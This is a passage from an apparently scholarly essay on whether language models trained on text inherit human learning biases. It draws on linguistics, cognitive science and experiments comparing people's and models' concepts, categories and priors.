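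Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik argue that monotone meanings are easier to learn. They trained neural networks from scratch to judge whether sentences containing invented quantifiers were true. Over thirty runs, the networks regularly learned "at least 4" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2". In a later experiment with a much wider range of quantifiers, networks took longer to learn less monotone meanings. Steinert-Threlkeld, Szymanik and Fausto Carcassi also trained chains of networks for 300 generations, starting with random quantifiers. Under many of the settings they tried, the quantifiers became almost completely monotone.

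People show a similar preference. In a large word-learning experiment, adults learned a new word for "at least 3" better than one for "an even number". The advantage for meanings that fit the universals also held among participants who matched the word to the wrong familiar quantifier, so it may not come only from expecting new words to resemble known quantifiers. Baboons also have more difficulty with rules that accept two cases but exclude those in between.

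This evidence supports premise 1 but complicates the argument from text. Networks that had not been trained on any human sentences learned monotone quantifiers more easily than non-monotone ones, so a text-trained model with the same preference may not have acquired it from text.

Factors other than ease of learning could also explain the pattern. Monotone quantifiers have shorter definitions in the formal notations used to model thought, and languages that balance simplicity and informativeness well contain more of them. In a comparison using the networks' results, ease of learning was a better predictor of how monotone a quantifier was than the length of its definition. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik nevertheless describe most of these findings as "how-possibly" explanations, which show that a cause could have produced the pattern but not that it did.

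The ease of learning word meanings may not explain every universal. No language seems to have a simple quantifier that depends on things outside the group its noun names. "Every student passed", for example, is a claim only about students. Yet neural networks learned both kinds of quantifier equally well. Adults found the unattested kind harder when the new word appeared in the frame "gleeb of the circles are red", but an earlier experiment without that frame found no difference. The restriction may therefore come from how sentences combine words.

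### How universal are the universals?

The linguists Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson argued in 2009 that languages differ so much at every level that hardly any universal holds without exception. Every possible order of subject, verb and object is used in some language. Some languages distinguish words by pitch, and others use clicks as consonants. Linguists have described languages that do not seem to distinguish nouns from verbs. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the universals that different supporters of an innate grammar had proposed and found little overlap.

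Exceptions to universals are a serious problem for the view that human biases strictly limit what a language can be. They are a much smaller problem for premise 1, because a mild preference should produce tendencies with exceptions. For example, languages that put the verb last tend to put words like "in" and "under" after the noun. Christiansen and Chater, in *Language as shaped by the brain* (2008), expect most universals to be tendencies like this one. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik measure how far a meaning departs from a universal, so a single exception does not decide whether the universal holds.

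### Four sources of structure

Languages get their structure from at least four sources: the biases of learners, the pressures of use, the world that people talk about, and historical accident. Names for numbers show all four. English speakers build "three hundred and five" from a few reusable words and a rule for combining them, which spares learners from memorising a separate word for every number. Frequently mentioned numbers tend to have short names, because this saves speakers effort. Most languages count in tens, and the next most common base is twenty. Linguists usually trace this to fingers and toes, a feature of the human body that is unrelated to how people generalise. The sounds of the word "ten" are an accident of the history of English.

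The source of other features is harder to identify. Some languages add an ending that marks who is doing something to whom, but only when a listener might otherwise be confused. Smith cites experiments in which learners reorganised an invented language in this way, as if learning itself included a bias towards efficient communication. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik cite a 2025 experiment by Smith and Jennifer Culbertson that points to use instead, because this pattern appeared only when participants used the language to communicate.

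Word order also shows how hard it is to separate pressures of use from learning biases. English speakers tend to move a long phrase to the end of a sentence, as in "John found under his bed the book he had been looking for all month". Speakers of Japanese, which puts the verb last, prefer long phrases first. Christiansen and Chater explain that both habits reduce the load on memory. The limit on memory could be called a pressure of use, since it affects speakers in the middle of a sentence. Christiansen and Chater also consider it a learning bias, because they regard learning a language as learning to process it.

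One experiment compared two invented languages, each with six types of sentence. The languages differed only in the word order of two types. People learned the language with the more natural order better, including the four sentence types that were identical in both. An awkward order in one part of a language can evidently make the rest harder to learn, so features may survive or disappear together.

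The world can affect a language in ways that look just like a learner's bias. In Perfors and Navarro's chains, for example, vocabularies followed gaps in the sizes or shades of the squares. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik suggest separating some of the influences on a language by adding them one at a time. Participants would first learn a set of words on their own, then use it with a partner, and finally pass it on to someone new. A change that first appears at one stage must depend on what that stage added. This method can't remove the biases that adult participants have acquired from their own languages, so Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik recommend running the same comparisons with artificial learners.

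### Did brains adapt to language instead?

A close fit between languages and learners could also have arisen because human brains evolved to suit language. Nativists hold that people have innate biases specific to language. Chomsky called these biases Universal Grammar, and he took them to be principles that underlie all languages but serve no obvious purpose. For example, English speakers know that "him" in "John sees him" cannot mean John, although a language without that restriction might seem to work just as well.

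Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom proposed in 1990 that natural selection could favour even arbitrary principles. They compared these principles to modem settings, where the choice hardly matters as long as both computers use the same ones. People born with the same principles as their neighbours would have understood them more easily. A model by Martin Nowak and colleagues partly supports this. Smith explains that selection in the model favours learners who consider few enough languages for a population to agree on one, but enough to learn the others spoken around them.

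Some nativists would also reject the objection from diversity. Norbert Hornstein and Cedric Boeckx define a universal as a property of the innate ability to acquire language, so a universal might appear in only one language, and a pattern found in every language might not be a universal. This definition protects the theory from languages that seem to contradict it, but it also means that surveys of languages, or large collections of text, offer little direct evidence for the theory.

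Christiansen and Chater argue that genes could not have adapted to arbitrary principles of language because languages changed too fast. Danish and Hindi developed from a common ancestor in less than 7,000 years, whereas archaic *Homo sapiens* took 100,000 years or more to develop into anatomically modern humans. A gene that helps children learn one grammatical form becomes a handicap when the form changes. Human populations also spread around the world, so if genes had adapted to local languages, people should learn their ancestors' language more easily than any other, but there is no sign that they do.

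Christiansen, Chater and Florencia Reali illustrated the argument with simulations in which each of 100 agents had 20 genes. Each gene favoured one of two versions of a grammatical principle or was neutral. When the language stayed fixed, genes that matched it soon spread, but when it changed, neutral genes spread instead. Agents' genes could also influence the direction of change, but if the language changed ten times as fast as the genes, biased genes spread only when this influence was very strong, at around 50% or more.

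Christiansen and Chater conclude that languages adapted to brains, because a language cannot survive unless people can learn it, whereas people can survive without a language. They attribute apparently arbitrary rules to perception, movement, memory limits, the structure of thought and the habits of conversation. For example, a speaker who says "John sees him" could have said "himself" to mean John, so listeners infer that "him" is someone else. Over generations, such an inference can become a grammatical rule.

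One objection is that biology does keep up with some fast-changing targets, such as the microbes that the immune system fights. Christiansen and Chater answer that the body can make new antibodies without losing the old ones, while a bias that helps with one form of language makes the opposite form harder to learn. In *Adaptation to moving targets* (2008), a commentary on the article, Barrett, Frankenhuis and Wilke agree that languages have largely adapted to brains. But they reject the claim that genes cannot adapt to a moving target, and they think only evidence can show what happened with language. Chater, Reali and Christiansen extended the simulations in *Restrictions on biological adaptation in language evolution* (2009) and still held that the genetic basis of language mostly predated language.

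Smith explains a weakness that Bart de Boer and Bill Thompson later found in that model. A neutral learner needs two attempts on average to hit on the right form. A learner with an 80% bias needs 1.25 attempts if the language has the preferred form, but five if it doesn't. The bias saves time only if the language has the preferred form more than 80% of the time. With a 95% bias, that threshold rises to 95%. When de Boer and Thompson removed this lopsided penalty, they found that under a wide range of conditions, moderate rates of language change made little difference to whether biased genes spread. So genes may well have failed to track arbitrary features of language, but the speed of change alone does not prove it.

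### Why innate biases may stay weak

Thompson, Kirby and Smith (2016), in *Culture Shapes the Evolution of Cognition*, argue against strong innate constraints without relying on how fast languages change. In their model, as Smith describes it, each learner has many genes, for example 100, and the share that favours one type of language sets the learner's prior. Learners are maximisers, and those who speak the same type of language as the people around them have more children.

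Suppose slightly more than half the genes happen to favour type A. Cultural transmission amplifies this small preference until nearly everyone speaks A. During this change, a bias towards A helps learners who hear ambiguous evidence, so natural selection favours it. Once A is dominant, almost everything learners hear points to A, so selection stops acting on the strength of the bias, as Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths argued in 2007.

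*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* reports two runs of the model, one in which the first learners could acquire only one type of language and one in which they had no preference. Both runs ended with a very weak bias and a language that nearly everyone spoke. Even the strict innate constraint decayed, because culture made it unnecessary. Thompson and colleagues conclude that weak biases "should be the default assumption" wherever culture is involved.

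This counts against strong innate constraints, but not against weak innate biases that are specific to language. It also depends on learners being close to maximisers, which is still uncertain. Smith points out that these models also simplify by treating biases as fixed at birth. English-speaking children learn to extend new nouns by shape as their vocabulary grows, so some of the biases that influence a language may come from learning one. The argument from text depends less on whether a bias is innate than on whether it had a recognisable effect on language.

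### Where bias is most likely to show

The best place to look for learners' biases is in features of language that neither the world nor the needs of conversation would determine on their own. Regularity is a strong candidate because chains of learners produce it from irregular languages, and it affects so many words and constructions that it could be visible even in a single language. The reuse of meaningful parts is another candidate, although the laboratory languages developed it only when something kept their words from becoming ambiguous.

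Quantifiers are also promising, because logic allows a vast number of meanings but languages have single words for only a narrow range of them. However, any one language has few simple quantifiers, so the pattern is convincing only across many languages. Similarly, the basic order of subject, verb and object is a poor candidate because each language usually has only one.

Ordinary nouns and verbs are weaker evidence of how people generalise, because a language's stock of them depends so much on the world and on people's practical needs. But they convey most of what a language expresses about animals, tools, feelings and other topics. A network could therefore learn a great deal of human conceptual structure from vocabulary even if most of that vocabulary reveals little about human learning biases.

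## Which human concepts can be recovered from text alone

The human concepts in a vocabulary help a network only if it can learn them by predicting text, as premise 3 claims it can. Researchers test this for inherited content by asking people and models the same questions and comparing the answers. Models do well on the categories of everyday objects and on qualities such as emotional tone, worse on the senses, and worst on bodily movement.

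### Comparing a mind with a network

A language model represents each word or description as a long list of numbers, called a vector. No single number corresponds to anything in a person's head, so researchers compare which things people and the model treat as similar. People rate how alike two things are, or pick the odd one out of three. A model can answer the same questions in words, or researchers can measure how close together its vectors lie. If people and a model both treat dogs as similar to wolves and cups as similar to mugs, they share some conceptual structure, even if they store it differently.

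Feature norms, which are large collections of people's answers about the properties of things, are another source of evidence. In some, people rate a given property, such as how strongly they experience flowers through smell, while in others they list whatever properties come to mind. Researchers also ask whether something belongs to a category and how typical a member it is. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

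Most studies report agreement as a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. People don't agree perfectly with each other, so researchers estimate a ceiling from how well some people's answers predict other people's.

### Objects and their categories

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most favourable results. It mainly uses a version of LLaMA3-70B that Meta trained only to predict text, so later training on human preferences cannot explain the result.

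Researchers gave a language model descriptions of objects, each paired with the right word, and then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". They treated the model's internal state just before it answered as its concept of the moon. After 24 example pairs, the model produced exactly the expected word 89% of the time.

These internal states matched human answers well. Assigning each object to the category with the most similar vectors reproduced people's categories 91% of the time. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 78%. The model's vectors also predicted people's ratings on scales such as the speed or size of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 such scales.

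The results were weaker when people had judged pictures. Participants picked the odd one out of three objects, and the model's vectors gave the same choice 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33% and the ceiling was about 68%, so the model got a little over halfway from chance to the ceiling. It did worst where people had relied on colour or texture.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the model was copying from its prompt. They gave it a misleading example that paired a description with a random label, then asked about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples of other objects, it returned to the ordinary word. The model evidently drew on its training, which could include dictionary definitions as well as patterns in everyday writing.

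### Typical members and narrow categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, studied the internal structure of categories. They gathered ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments and compared them with the vectors of more than 40 models. To find each model's own categories, they used k-means, which sorts items into clusters so that each item lies close to the centre of its cluster.

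The clusters matched human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT, an early model with only 340 million weights, scored 0.60, and word vectors, which are older still, came close to modern models. A network can apparently learn to group chairs with tables from little more than which words occur together.

Typicality was harder to recover. If a model's vectors reflected it, "robin" would lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. However, the result depends on how researchers extract the information. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment that asked ChatGPT to rate typicality. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.60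 to 0.64.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress categories more than people do. They give each set of categories a score:

L = I(X; C) + β D

I(X; C) measures how much knowing an item's category narrows down which item it is. For eight items, it is 0 bits if they all share one category, 1 bit if they form two categories of four, and 3 bits if each has its own category. D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category, and β sets how much D counts towards the score. A low score means that a few categories cover all the items with little variation inside each category.

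The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories in every comparison. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour efficiency, while people keep variety that helps them reason flexibly. But the method puts human categories at a disadvantage, because D measures spread among a model's vectors and k-means is designed to minimise that spread. People did not form categories such as "furniture" for that purpose. The result therefore shows that human categories are not the tightest clusters in a model's space, which is a weaker claim than saying that models lose more meaning than people do.

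Models also have trouble with narrower categories. Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers to name types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs or pasta, and gave models the same task. Of the names that LLaMA-3.1-70B produced, 82% appeared in a large collection of Italian text. Many of the others extended a real naming pattern too far. For example, "red fir of California" was modelled on the names of real firs. The figures for two models with image training were 57% and 69%, but those models were much smaller.

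### The senses and the body

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of sounds, colours and tastes. The models received each item as text, such as a colour code, along with three example ratings from people. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of musical instruments. The consonant result is better than it looks, because the ratings of one half of the participants correlated at only 0.46 with those of the other half.

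The models even rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do. Lupyan and colleagues cite these results as evidence that models can recover the world as humans perceive it by predicting text. But GPT-4 explained its pitch ratings in terms of octaves and harmonic ratios, which it could have learned from books about music. Text contains much of what musicians and scientists have worked out about perception, so close agreement with human ratings does not prove that ordinary conversation carries the same information.

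Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, comparing people's ratings of about 4,442 everyday words with those of four models. Seven scales covered qualities such as emotional tone, size and how easy something is to imagine. Six measured how much people experience a thing through each sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a part of the body. For each model and scale, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table counts the cases where they found no such shortfall.

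| Kind of scale | GPT-3.5 and PaLM (text only) | GPT-4 and Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, imaginability and similar | 6 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Senses | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Bodily movement | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The text-only models fell short on every scale for the senses and movement. Only GPT-4 succeeded on any of those scales, with six successes. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe their movements in words, and that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

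If images were responsible for the improvement, it should be greatest on scales related to vision, and Xu, Peng and colleagues found that it was. How strongly a scale relates to vision explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Ratings of touch also improved, perhaps because people can often see whether something is soft or rough.

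However, these models differ in more than their exposure to images, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of images. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over earlier models was about the same for colour as for pitch and taste, which suggests that the advantage came from better training on text. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4's ratings were more human-like than GPT-4o's, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on sound as well as images. Both models' ratings still differed more from people's ratings than people's ratings differed from each other.

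### Information that models have but don't volunteer

More recent models rate words much as people do, but they seem to give different answers from people when the questions are open-ended. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one task, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly each word relates to colour, emotion or morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models generally did better.

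In another task, the models listed properties or situations that they associated with 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups: the senses and movement, inner states, social life, and verbal associations. They checked whether the same words prompted the same kinds of answer from people and models. The best model's correlation was 0.38, against a ceiling of about 0.97. Models gave more verbal associations than people and mentioned feelings and other inner states less often. The models' answers resembled one another's more than they resembled people's, and larger models did no better.

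German speakers gave the human answers to the second task, and the models received English translations of the words. Translation is unlikely to explain the gap, because a separate comparison that needed no translation gave almost the same result, 0.37 against a ceiling of 0.92.

A model can have information about a human concept without using it as people would. For the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human ceiling when they rated properties, but only 32% when they listed them. Training on images did not close the gap. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models with only pretraining were moderately closer to people, so some of the difference comes from later training.

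### What people born blind learn from language

People blind from birth can show how much a human can learn about appearance from language. If language leaves out some fact about how things look, both they and a text-trained model should have difficulty learning it. The comparison is inexact, because blind people can also touch and hear things and have the innate capacities of humans.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked sighted people and people born blind to sort the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

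This is surprising if blind people learn mainly from descriptions, because colour is the easiest of the three to describe. On an index of how consistently sighted people described their groups of animals, colour scored 0.47, texture 0.17 and shape 0.11. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that crows are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers, but not that they are black. Blind participants' colour groups also slightly followed biological relatedness, while sighted participants' colour groups did not.

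People can infer some facts about colour if they know what an object is for. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups expected more colours in a book of fairy tales than in an instruction manual. Blind participants' estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with other people's ratings of how useful colour is to each object. One blind participant explained that bright colours attract children's attention.

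A text-only version of GPT-4 also gave more colours to objects that benefit from them. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of individual blind participants, compared with 0.59 between blind individuals and a sighted group. Some of its answers were odd. For example, its estimate for scrapbooking tape was far higher than people's. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about what the makers of objects want or draws on its memory of an enormous amount of text.

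Models seem to do better than blind people on colours that can't be inferred from other knowledge. In earlier experiments, about half of blind participants said that bananas are yellow and polar bears are white, while all sighted participants did. Text-trained GPT-4 answers brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, a kind of salamander. Models and blind people can both learn about appearance from language, but they may do so differently. Blind people rely heavily on what they understand about animals and objects, while models can also learn isolated facts from more text than anyone could read.

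### What people leave unsaid

Kim and colleagues showed that colours are easy to describe, but people may rarely mention them. A writer has little reason to call a crow black when every reader already knows it is. This is an example of reporting bias, the tendency to leave out what everyone takes for granted. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example of "people murder", which is a more common phrase than "people breathe", and cites 2013 work on the problem by Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme.

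Suppose people write about 1,000 bananas, of which 900 are yellow and 100 are green. Readers will assume that a banana is yellow, so writers mention the colour of only 1% of the yellow ones. Green is worth mentioning, so they do so for 30% of the green ones. The text then contains 9 yellow bananas and 30 green ones, and a model that took these counts at face value would conclude that about three quarters of bananas are green. In general,

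share of colour mentions that are c = P(c) m(c) / Σ P(c′) m(c′)

where P(c) is how common colour c is, m(c) is how often writers mention it when they have the chance, and the sum covers every colour. A learner who knew how often writers mention each colour could reverse the distortion by dividing 9 by 0.01 and 30 by 0.3.

Innate knowledge could be especially hard to recover from text because writers almost never need to mention what everyone expects from infancy, so m is close to zero.

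The usual reply is that larger models infer what writers leave out. Hauptman and colleagues report that smaller models are sometimes misled by how often words appear together and say that a banana is green, whereas modern large models readily give the colours that sighted people expect. Text contains plenty of indirect evidence of a banana's colour, since writers describe bananas turning yellow as they ripen and compare yellow things to bananas.

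*Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) found that even simple word vectors can capture which adjectives people associate with which colours. The vectors pick up these associations from words that appear in similar contexts, even if the words don't appear together. Vectors trained on fiction predicted people's answers better than GPT-4 did, so the choice of text can matter more than a model's size.

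This reply works only when the omitted fact affects something people do write. The colour of a banana affects shopping, cooking and comparisons, but the part the torso plays in an everyday action rarely affects anything else in a text. Images do not automatically solve the problem, because models often learn from pictures with captions, and people who write captions also leave out the obvious. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* examines this form of reporting bias.

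### Learning from people and learning about nature

Reporting bias could hide a human expectation that shaped language. Other human biases may never have needed to shape language. *Language Acquisition Meets Language Evolution* (Chater and Christiansen, 2010) distinguishes learning to coordinate with other people (C-induction) from learning about the natural world (N-induction).

If a natural process produces the numbers 1, 2, 3, an observer has too little evidence to tell whether it will continue with 4, go back to 2 or stay at 3. But if the task is to match other people's continuation, the answer is easy, because nearly everyone will say 4, 5, 6. A shared bias helps people coordinate even if it is a poor guide to nature.

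Chater and Christiansen see language learning as a clear case of coordination. Nodding means "yes" in northern Europe and "no" in Greece, and a child only has to do what the people nearby do. Since earlier learners shaped the language, a child with similar biases will tend to guess correctly. Learning to catch a ball is different because the ball follows the laws of physics, so the child needs expectations that match how it moves, whether or not other people share them.

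On this account, languages have to fit the biases that people use to learn from one another, but not the ones they use to catch balls. Chater and Christiansen also argue that natural selection is much more likely to have produced specialised biases for dealing with nature than for learning language, because the behaviour of light and solid objects has been far more stable than any language. If so, much of what is innate and specific in the human mind may concern things that languages never had to fit. Text could then contain many human concepts but little trace of these innate biases.

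But Chater and Christiansen themselves think that human concepts strongly influence what words mean, and that the way people think about time has probably influenced tenses. Biases about nature can therefore still affect language indirectly, by shaping the thoughts people want to express.

They also suggest, somewhat speculatively, that innate constraints play a large part in some kinds of coordination, including understanding other minds and basic cooperation. These are among the most common subjects of fiction and conversation, so innate concepts are not the same as the concepts missing from text, though the two may overlap.

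### Keys in a drawer

Object permanence, the expectation that things continue to exist when they are out of sight, is a good test of both arguments. Chater and Christiansen say that children need to understand persistent objects to deal with the physical world, and they tentatively include basic intuitions about physics among the abilities that depend most on innate constraints. Writers almost never state this expectation, even when they describe someone closing a drawer with keys inside.

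To predict stories well, a language model needs the idea that objects still exist when they are hidden. If a character puts her keys in a drawer at night and opens the drawer in the morning, the next sentence is more likely to mention keys than an umbrella. Over millions of such passages, a model that tracks hidden objects will make fewer errors. Verbs such as "hide", "lose" and "find" also make little sense unless objects persist.

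Because of reporting bias, people rarely write that objects stay where they are left, but text still contains plenty of evidence that they do. Stories probably exaggerate how often things disappear, just as text exaggerates how many bananas are green. But when a character's keys are missing, she searches for them or suspects a thief, which shows that she expected them to be there.

The distinction between coordination and nature identifies precise physical expectations as harder to recover. When a ball rolls behind a sofa, an observer can expect it to come out at a particular place and moment. "The ball rolled behind the sofa" is consistent with many speeds and directions, and speakers can use it whether their expectations are precise or vague. Languages don't need to adapt to this kind of knowledge, and writers rarely have a reason to spell it out. A model could therefore learn that the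 ball still exists without learning when to expect it.

Text also gives little indication of whether a shared belief is innate or learned. People born expecting objects to persist would write the same stories about lost keys as people who learned as babies that objects persist. A network trained on either group's stories could acquire the human belief that hidden things continue to exist, but the stories would not show whether the writers were born with it.

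## Whether training on language also passes on the bias that shaped it

When a network learns from stories that keys stay in a closed drawer, it acquires a human belief. This doesn't imply Premise 4's further claim, that the network may also come to generalise as people do. Similarly, learning English doesn't give someone a preference for English-like languages.

Suppose English verbs are mostly regular because generations of learners preferred regular forms. A network trained on English will learn to add "-ed" to most verbs, and its English would be equally good whether or not it acquired that preference. If it is then given an invented language in which verbs switch at random between two endings, it might settle on one ending, as chains of human learners do, or copy the mixture exactly.

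Evidence of inherited bias therefore has to come from new material. It also needs a comparison, because a network that improves at everything will also improve at tasks people find easy. It would be more convincing if the network got better at tasks that suit people and worse at similar tasks that don't.

### Grids that people expect

Kumar and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases*. They first sampled people's expectations about 4-by-4 grids of red and white squares. Each participant saw a grid with one square covered and chose that square's colour so that the grid would follow "a very simple rule". The next participant received the completed grid with a different square covered. This is a form of Gibbs sampling, which Griffiths and Kalish recognised in their convergence proof, so the frequency of each grid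 should be about equal to its probability under people's shared prior.

For comparison, the researchers trained a small neural network to fill in covered squares in the human grids, which it did with more than 99% accuracy. They then generated control grids by the same procedure, starting from random grids, but with the network making every choice instead of a person. The two sets had similar statistics. The human grids had 8.4 red squares on average and the control grids had 7.4, which was not a significant difference.

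The grids served as boards in a game somewhat like Battleships. The player starts with one red square visible and uncovers squares one by one, trying to find all the red ones while exposing as few white ones as possible. A player who has good expectations about the pattern makes fewer mistakes. People did better on the human grids than on the control grids. An artificial agent that learned by trial and error did better on the control grids, although it had practised only on human grids. Training on the products of a human bias had left the agent with a different bias.

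Kumar and colleagues then gave some agents a second task during training. A separate group of people had described 500 of the human grids in their own words, and a text-trained model had turned each description into a vector. While playing, the agent also had to predict the vector for the hidden grid. Its training minimised

loss = L(play) + c × L(description)

where L(play) measures how badly the agent plays, L(description) is the average squared error in its predicted vector, and c sets how much the second task counts. Other agents predicted vectors for literal descriptions, which listed the row and column of every red square, or predicted the grid itself. Two more learned from computer programs that draw the grids.

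| What the agent also learned to predict | Where it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Control grids |
| Literal lists of red squares | Control grids |
| The grid itself | No significant difference |
| People's descriptions | Human grids |
| Programs made only of basic commands | No significant difference |
| Programs that could reuse stored routines | Human grids |

The agent that learned from people's descriptions did better on the human grids than any other agent. On the control grids it did worse than the agent with no second task, so the descriptions had not improved its play in general.

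Kumar and colleagues attribute the result to abstraction. A literal list describes a grid completely, but a person may write "U shape", which is shorter and picks out what the grid has in common with others. The programs support this explanation. Software that could store repeated sequences of commands as new routines found shorter programs, and these programs tended to be short for the grids that people described briefly. Without stored routines, the lengths of the descriptions and programs were not significantly correlated. Predicting the shorter, more abstract representations may therefore have pushed the agent towards the concepts people use.

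An agent could also acquire a similar bias from programs with the right abstractions, so language wasn't essential. The conditions were also unusually favourable. The grids had only 16 squares, and people had described the same grids on which the agent practised, whereas most text doesn't come paired with the tasks a network will later face. The experiment shows that human descriptions can pass on a bias when someone pairs them with the training tasks, but Kumar and colleagues leave open whether this works in more natural settings.

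### What children learn from their nouns

Toddlers seem to acquire a bias from ordinary words. Psychologists show a child an unfamiliar object, give it a made-up name and ask which other objects share the name. Two-year-olds usually choose an object of the same shape, even if others match in colour or texture. Psychologists call this the shape bias.

The review *Beyond modeling abstractions* reports that children's attention to shape increases with the number of nouns they know. That correlation could mean that attention to shape helps children learn nouns. In 2002, however, the psychologist Linda Smith and colleagues intensively taught 17-month-olds names for categories of objects that shared a shape. The toddlers developed a shape bias earlier than usual, and their vocabularies grew much more than a control group's. *Brain Measures of Toddlers' Shape Recognition Predict Language and Cognitive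 Skills* calls one explanation the attentional learning account. On this account, children notice that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape, so they learn to attend to shape when they hear a new name.

If the bias comes from the words, differently organised words should produce a different bias. In *Beyond the Shape of Things*, Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021) spent seven weeks teaching twelve 17-month-olds to attend to the function of objects when naming them. These infants came to extend new names to objects with the same function, as adults tend to. Twelve others, who saw the same objects without names or demonstrations, did not. The groups were small, and because the trained infants received both names and demonstrations, the experiment can't show how much the names contributed.

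Simple arithmetic shows how vocabulary could become a bias. Suppose a learner doesn't know what proportion of nouns go by shape and at first considers every proportion equally likely. After n nouns that all go by shape, the learner should expect the next one to do so with probability

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

which is 67% after one noun, 92% after ten and 99% after a hundred. So a bias can pass from a language to its learners if it has left the same mark on many separate words.

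A bias learned this way matches the pattern in the language, which may be stronger than the preference that produced it. Nouns may also not be the only source of children's shape bias, whereas a text-trained model has only words to learn from. Theorists still disagree about what expectations lie behind the bias, and *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* links it to earlier improvements in how children see shapes.

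### How a collection of text could become a prior

Models might learn biases from text much as toddlers seem to learn them from nouns. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that the ability to learn from a prompt is a predictable result of learning to predict text. Any large collection mixes many kinds of document, such as recipes, court judgments and glossaries. A model predicts better if it uses the beginning of a document to work out which kind it is reading. For an ideal predictor,

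P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word | s, text so far) P(s | text so far)

where s is a kind of document and the sum runs over all kinds. Bayes' rule gives the last term, and the prior in that calculation is how common each kind was in training. The mixture of texts thus becomes the model's prior.

Suppose 80% of the training passages that introduce a new noun apply it to things of the same shape, and the other 20% apply it to things of the same colour. When a prompt calls a red square a "blick", an ideal predictor with no other clue will give an 80% chance that a blue square is also a blick. The predictor would have learned this inductive bias towards shape entirely from text.

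Riechers and colleagues support their account with experiments on artificial data and focus on prompts that resemble the training text. But inherited bias matters most on new material, where a real network may depart from the ideal, so researchers have to measure the biases that models actually have.

### Reading a model's priors from its answers

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted the transmission chain in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They repeated three steps to find GPT-4's prior for how long men live.

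1. Tell the model a man's current age and ask what age he will reach.
2. Pick a new age at random between 1 and the model's answer.
3. Ask the question again with the new age, in a fresh prompt.

The model's weights never change, so every link in the chain is the same learner. If the model answers as if sampling from its posterior, the convergence theorem implies that its answers will eventually follow its prior. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question and compared the results with those of human chains.

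In one task, GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments had an active gene when a certain protein was absent and how many of 16 did when it was present, then estimated the protein's effect. GPT-4's prior for the strength of causes looked much like people's, but the researchers compared the two only by eye, using published plots of the human results. They also used GPT-4's prior to predict its answers to further questions. When the protein could activate the gene, the predictions correlated with the answers at 0.86, barely above the 0.85 for a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. When the protein could suppress the gene, the correlations were 0.79 for GPT-4's prior and 0.72 for the flat prior, but the flat prior had a slightly smaller average error.

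GPT-4's most common answers also matched people's for six everyday quantities, including the running times of films and the baking times of cakes. This is weaker evidence of inherited bias, because a model can learn baking times from recipes. The reigns of pharaohs are more revealing because people's expectations differ from the facts. People overestimate the reigns, apparently because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, but GPT-4 gave more accurate answers.

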